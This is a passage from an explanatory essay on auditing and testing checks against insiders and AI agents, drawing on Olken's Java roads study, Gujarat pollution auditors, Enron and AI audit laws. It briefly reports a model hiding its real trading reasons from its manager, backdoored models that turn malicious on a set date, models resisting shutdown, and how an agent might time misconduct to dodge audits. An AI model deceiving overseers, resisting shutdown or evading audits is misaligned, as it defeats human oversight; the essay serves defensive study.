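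The developer can log every command and every word the model writes, though what it writes may be misleading. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a model traded shares on an illegal tip and then hid its real reasons from its manager. They warn that a model's step-by-step reasoning is not a literal record of how it reached its answer, and that people's explanations of their own decisions have the same weakness.

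Finally, researchers can look inside the model, which no investigator could do with Ames. They use mathematical probes to find where it represents particular information, which may help them judge whether its answers are accurate. But Martin and Mercer describe this work as early-stage, and a company that only rents a model over the internet usually can't inspect its internal workings.

### A few disloyal employees or a shared fault

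Serious disloyalty among vetted staff seems to be rare. Camp and Williams cite a count of more than 150 espionage cases in the United States since 1947. Many more people than that have had access to secrets, although the count leaves out spies who were never caught. Organisations have designed their checks on the assumption that disloyalty is rare, since a two-person rule works well if most possible partners are honest.

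If 1,000 employees each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, there is a 63% chance that at least one is disloyal and practically no chance that most are. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being misaligned, there is a 99.9% chance that none of its 1,000 copies is misaligned and a 0.1% chance that all are. Both groups have one disloyal member on average. An employer should expect occasional betrayals and limit the damage each one can do. The owner of the copies will probably have no trouble, but may have every agent working against it at once, including those that check the others.

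When an organization runs many copies of a model, it is worthwhile to spend far more on vetting that model than on vetting a person. When Schneier wrote, clearing someone for top-secret work cost the US government about $4,000. Clearing 1,000 people would have cost $4 million, and the owner of 1,000 copies could spend that much examining the one model.

Faults shared by every copy of a model are also easier to notice once the model is at work. If a model does something harmful in one task in 10,000, and 1,000 copies each do 100 tasks a day, together they will commit about ten harmful acts a day. An employee who did harm at the same rate but handled 20 tasks a day would commit one about every two working years. Catching one copy is also a reason to suspect all the others, whereas the FBI learned little about Hanssen's colleagues from catching him.

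This advantage disappears if the fault stays dormant. Martin and Mercer cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to start behaving maliciously on a certain date. Later safety training did not fully remove the deception. Copies with such a fault could all pass their tests, work honestly for months and then start behaving maliciously on the same day.

Removing an AI agent from duty is also more disruptive than removing a person. A nuclear site can take one technician off the job while it investigates, and her colleagues carry on. If a company suspects one copy of a model, replacing it with another copy achieves nothing, and the company may have to stop every copy. A manager whose whole operation depends on that model will be reluctant to stop it, just as the Army was reluctant to lose a psychiatrist. The decision will be easier if the company has staff or a different model ready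 to take over the essential work.

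## Auditing and testing the check

A company will stop a suspect AI model only if it finds out that something is wrong. Vetting and approval both miss some bad acts. An audit gives someone else a chance to catch them later, when the results are known and there is no deadline.

Suppose a clerk at the printing firm invented a supplier in March, and his manager approved the invoices. In November an outside auditor picks 100 of the year's payments, phones the suppliers, and finds that the number on one invoice is the clerk's own. The audit is too late to stop the March payment, but it can stop the one he planned for December. Knowing that the auditor phones suppliers may also have deterred another clerk from trying the same fraud, though the accounts would not show this.

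### How many audits it takes to deter a thief

A clerk who cares only about money compares what a theft would bring him with what he expects to lose by it. Let *a* be the share of cases that the firm audits, *d* the chance that an auditor who examines a fraud recognises it, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain. The theft is a bad bet if

*a* × *d* × *F* > *G*

Suppose the clerk would gain £10,000, getting caught would cost him £100,000 in fines and lost wages, and auditors recognise half of the frauds they examine. The firm then has to audit more than 20% of cases. If he must also pay back the money, getting caught costs him £110,000, and auditing a little over 18% of cases is enough.

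Better auditors can replace some of the audits. If they recognised every fraud instead of half, the firm could halve its 20% audit rate. A heavier penalty would also allow fewer audits, but it can't take more than a person has. A clerk who is about to retire abroad may have just £15,000 at stake. Even if the firm audited every case, a theft would cost him only £7,500 on average, which is less than he gains.

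The clerk also has to believe that the audits will happen, and he must not know which payments they will cover. If the firm audits a fifth of its payments but always picks the largest, it never audits the small ones.

### Missing gravel in Java

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment that tested whether audits reduce theft. In 2003, 608 Indonesian villages were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rock and gravel. The government typically gave each village about $8,800 for its projects. Olken picked areas at random, and the 283 villages in them were told before construction began that government auditors would certainly come. The auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting. The other villages faced the usual 4% chance of an audit.

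To measure the theft, engineers dug ten small holes in each finished road and estimated how much material it contained. They also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand always blows off the lorries, so he had four short test roads built to measure how much is lost without theft.

About 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing in the ordinary villages, compared with 19.2% in the villages that expected an audit. Estimates of the reduction ranged from 4.8 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the statistical method, and Olken settled on about eight. The difference between the groups is more reliable than either percentage, because the percentages depend on how well the test roads represented normal losses.

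The effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Auditors visited some villages during construction and the rest only after the engineers had finished measuring, but Olken found no significant difference between the two groups.

Auditing every village still left almost a fifth of the money unaccounted for. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but mostly with paperwork. Half had not kept the daily ledger properly, 38% had mishandled the bidding by suppliers, and 17% had too few receipts. A missing receipt for 300 sacks of cement is suspicious but doesn't prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. If only one audit in twenty leads to a penalty, the penalty has to be more than twenty times the gain to deter a thief, even when auditors examine everything.

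Olken's results for village heads fit this explanation. He estimated that audits reduced missing spending to about 6% where the head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose from a public scandal.

Some officials may also have replaced stealing with a benefit that the auditors did not check. In the audited villages, officials' relatives got more of the jobs on the road. But officials worried about the audit might also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

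Olken also tried a cheaper kind of monitoring. He sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials explained how they had spent the money, and in some villages he included an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending hardly fell on average. The invitations reduced missing wages, probably because workers notice when somebody else pockets their pay, but had no effect on missing gravel.

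That average may hide a difference between villages where an audit was planned and those where none was. In *Monitoring Corruption*, a later paper on the same experiment, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) found that involving villagers had a large effect where no audit was planned and no effect where one was. They argue that people leave the checking to the auditors when they expect an audit. Some of the nurses who checked medicines in pairs behaved similarly. A company that starts auditing its AI agents should therefore watch whether the staff who approve the agents' actions become less careful.

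### Auditors paid by the people they audit

The auditors in Java worked for the government. Most companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client.

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after admitting that its accounts had overstated its profits. Andersen's staff had shredded documents about Enron as an investigation approached, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

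The threat of losing the whole business, about as heavy a penalty as an audit firm can face, did not keep Andersen honest. One likely reason is that the penalty and the gain fell on different people. The partners who dealt with Enron stood to lose their largest client if they were strict, while the harm from a scandal would fall on tens of thousands of colleagues who had never worked on the account.

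Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. It created an oversight body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. The Act also restricts the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and it requires a committee of independent directors, instead of managers, to hire the auditor. Three former chairmen of the US financial regulator wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it, and companies still pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

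### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested such a reform in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor each year to measure what they released into the air and water. The auditor sent the results to the state regulator.

Plants could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them. This happened under rules that looked strict. The same firm could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports.

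Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for boiler dust, an air pollutant. When independent teams repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, as if the auditors had picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers changed the auditors' position in four ways:

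1. The researchers assigned the auditor at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. The auditors knew this would happen but not where.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

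Under the old arrangement, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The reform cut that share by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. The plants also became cleaner, and the dirtiest improved most.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much each contributed, but they probably depend on one another. A higher fee alone might not make an auditor more honest, since he could still take a bribe. With rechecks alone, he would still need a reputation for leniency to win his next client. The old limit of three consecutive years with the same client plainly wasn't enough, which is a reason to doubt that regularly changing auditors would have fixed the problem that Sarbanes–Oxley left open.

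The same firms in Gujarat gave more honest pollution reports under one set of rules than under another in the same year, which is strong evidence that their incentives mattered more than their character. Duflo and colleagues warn against assuming that the result holds in other industries, and checking AI agents is very different from auditing pollution.

### Two weeks away from the desk

Making employees take leave is a much cheaper way to audit their work. American bank regulators have long recommended that staff in sensitive jobs spend two consecutive weeks a year away from work while someone else does their job.

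Many frauds need daily attention. For example, a bookkeeper might steal a customer's £2,000 payment, cover the gap with the next customer's payment, and keep covering each new gap the same way. He has to be at his desk whenever a customer asks about a bill. If a colleague takes over for two weeks, she will probably get a call from a customer who has paid but is still receiving reminders. She can notice the problem without suspecting anybody or knowing anything about fraud.

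Jérôme Kerviel's fraud at Société Générale was also vulnerable to mandatory leave, because he had to keep cancelling his invented trades in time to avoid detection. Leave would not catch a thief who steals once and needs no cover-up. It also fails if nobody else does the employee's work while he is away, or if he can log in remotely.

A company could give an AI agent the equivalent of employee leave, at almost no cost, by assigning its work to a person or a different model for two weeks. The replacement might find unexplained payments or a scheduled job that nobody requested.

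### How organisations spoil their own tests

Unlike an audit, a test creates an event, such as a mock attack, to see whether the check responds. Staff have a strong incentive to get a good result and can often arrange one.

Bunn and Sagan describe a 2004 finding by the US Department of Energy's inspector general that guards at Y-12 had cheated in security exercises, years before the nun and her companions got in. Up to three weeks before a mock attack, managers at Wackenhut, the company that supplied the guards, told them which buildings the attackers would target, how many attackers there would be and where they would stage a diversion. The guards parked trucks as barricades. Managers swapped in their best people and kept extra officers on standby. Several participants said that guards had also disabled the sensors on their laser-tag equipment so that hits would not register.

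Wackenhut's guards received scores of "outstanding", and the company collected $2.2 million in bonuses. The bonuses made the scores less reliable because they gave managers a reason to leak the test plans. A company that pays its AI reviewers for high test scores should expect someone to learn the test's contents in advance.

A test can mislead even when nobody cheats. The Gujarat auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly on the day. The Russian institute switched off its American radiation monitor only on Thursdays, so an inspector who picked one weekday at random would have had a one in five chance of discovering the practice.

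Audits that only review paperwork can miss even more. Bunn and Sagan mention cases in the United States and Russia in which nuclear guards patrolled with unloaded guns, apparently because their managers worried about accidental shots. A roster would have shown an armed guard at every post. Auditors found the NSA's unlocked server racks only because they visited the rooms.

Equipment needs testing by somebody who wants to defeat it. Many organisations rely on tamper-evident seals, which should show whether anyone has opened a container. In a study that Bunn and Sagan cite, researchers defeated all 120 types they tried, without leaving signs that the usual inspections would have caught. The seals were in common use and included sophisticated fibre-optic ones. The researchers used materials from hardware shops and took about five minutes on average. Edward Agar had exploited the same weakness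 in 1855, when he resealed the railway's bullion boxes.

### Testing the people who check an AI agent

Bunn and Sagan point out that realistic tests are difficult at a nuclear site. Guards may shoot somebody if they believe a mock attack is real, but they aren't really being tested if they know it is staged.

The people who review an AI agent are easier to test. A company can mix harmful requests, such as a payment to a false account, in with the real ones and set the software to block them even if the reviewer approves. She can't tell which requests are tests, and the tests do no harm. The share of test requests she approves is a direct estimate of *q*, the chance that she approves a harmful act, which the introductory calculation had to assume.

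A precise estimate takes many tests. A reviewer who approves 10% of harmful requests has a 4% chance of refusing all of the first 30. Thirty refusals in a row are therefore fairly good evidence that *q* is below 10%, but the company would need about 300 in a row to show with similar confidence that it is below 1%.

The planted requests have to be as deceptive as anything a misaligned agent might send. If they contain obvious blunders, the company learns only how well its reviewer catches obvious blunders. Somebody outside the reviewing team should write them, and neither the reviewer nor the agent should be able to find them in advance. Planting a few each week would also help keep the reviewer alert.

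### What audits can do about an AI agent

Audits deter the clerk only if he minds the penalty. A company can shut down or retrain an AI agent, but nobody knows whether a given agent would mind. If it wouldn't, *F* is zero and no number of audits will deter it.

Some models in the peer-preservation experiments tried to prevent a shutdown, so the threat of shutdown might influence some agents. But an agent that wants to avoid shutdown could also hide its acts better, or wait for a larger gain. With a penalty of £100,000, an audit rate of 25% and a detection rate of 50%, the expected loss from stealing is £12,500. This deters thefts worth less than that, but a patient insider will behave well until a much larger theft is possible.

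Audits can still discover what an agent has done, whatever it wants. If auditors pick each act with probability *a*, independently of the others, and recognise a bad one with probability *d*, the chance that they find at least one of *n* bad acts is

1 − (1 − *a* × *d*)ⁿ

For a company that audits 5% of its agent's acts, this gives:

| Number of bad acts | Chance of finding at least one if auditors recognise every bad act | The same if they recognise half |
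|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% |

If auditors review a random 5% of actions, an agent that skims a little from every payment will almost certainly leave evidence in the sample. If the auditors recognise every bad act they review, they will catch the agent at its twentieth theft on average. At £500 a theft, the company will have lost about £10,000 by then, which it can probably survive. If the agent instead deletes the company's only backup, the auditors have a 5% chance of reviewing the deletion, and the data will already be gone. Irreversible acts therefore need approval beforehand, however good the audits are.

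The company also has to choose whether to sample whole jobs or individual acts. Suppose the agent commits all 50 bad acts during a single overnight job. If auditors read 5% of jobs in full, they have only a 5% chance of seeing any of them. If they read 5% of individual acts instead, they have a 92% chance of seeing at least one, but it may look harmless without the rest of the job. They could use the sample of individual acts to choose which jobs to read in full.

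Auditors should draw the sample only after the acts have taken place. An agent that could see the sample beforehand would know when to behave, much as Robert Hanssen knew whether the FBI was investigating him.

Software can read every log, which raises *a* to 100%. The limit is then the auditors' ability to recognise a bad act, as it was in Java. If a language model reads the logs, it may be too lenient, as METR found when it used one to examine the Hugging Face attack. But the company can keep the logs and search all of last year's when it learns about a new trick, whereas an employee's conversations and glances at other people's screens leave no such record.

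### Who audits the AI developers

A developer can run all of these checks on its own agents and report whatever it likes. In 2026, American lawmakers and the White House both turned to outside auditors.

Illinois Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York's law required only one audit, when a developer first became large enough to qualify. The Illinois audits apply to probably only a handful of companies, those that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

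The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Developers must then publish a safety framework, which has to cover the risk that a model used inside the company could get around its oversight. The auditor checks compliance with the framework requirements. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the reports, and the public will see a redacted summary, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

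The developer hires the auditor. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither may have a financial interest in the other and that payment cannot depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

The White House took a voluntary route. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, along with OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports. Each company promised four layers of control:

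- internal controls that monitor its models, including for hacking
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

The accord fits on one page, and Trump described its approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify how to test the models. Officials from the administration's AI task force have since met the companies and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The task force's report on AI is due in early February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced it on 4 October.

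The arrangements differ most in who has power over the auditor:

| Audit | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, mostly as a formality |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of readings |
| US public companies under Sarbanes–Oxley | A committee of the company's board | The company | A separate oversight body |
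| Illinois law, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | State officials receive the reports |
| White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | A committee of the company's board receives the reports |

Illinois and the accord are closer to Gujarat's old system than to the experiment. A state could move towards the experiment by charging developers a fee, using it to pay auditors, and assigning the auditors at random from a list of qualified firms. The draw would be small because there are so few developers and probably not many more competent auditors, but a developer still couldn't dismiss an auditor for being strict.

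Audits of AI developers would be harder to recheck than pollution readings. An engineering college could repeat a pollution reading within a couple of weeks, using the same method, and compare the results. An auditor of an AI developer may have to judge whether a safeguard is adequate, and two honest experts could disagree. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected during the Illinois debate that the law would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations".

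The objection applies less to the parts of an audit that deal with questions of fact, such as whether two people approved every transfer of a model's weights last year. A second auditor could check a random fifth of those transfers for both approvals. He could also send the developer's reviewers a few new harmful requests and compare their answers with the first auditor's report.
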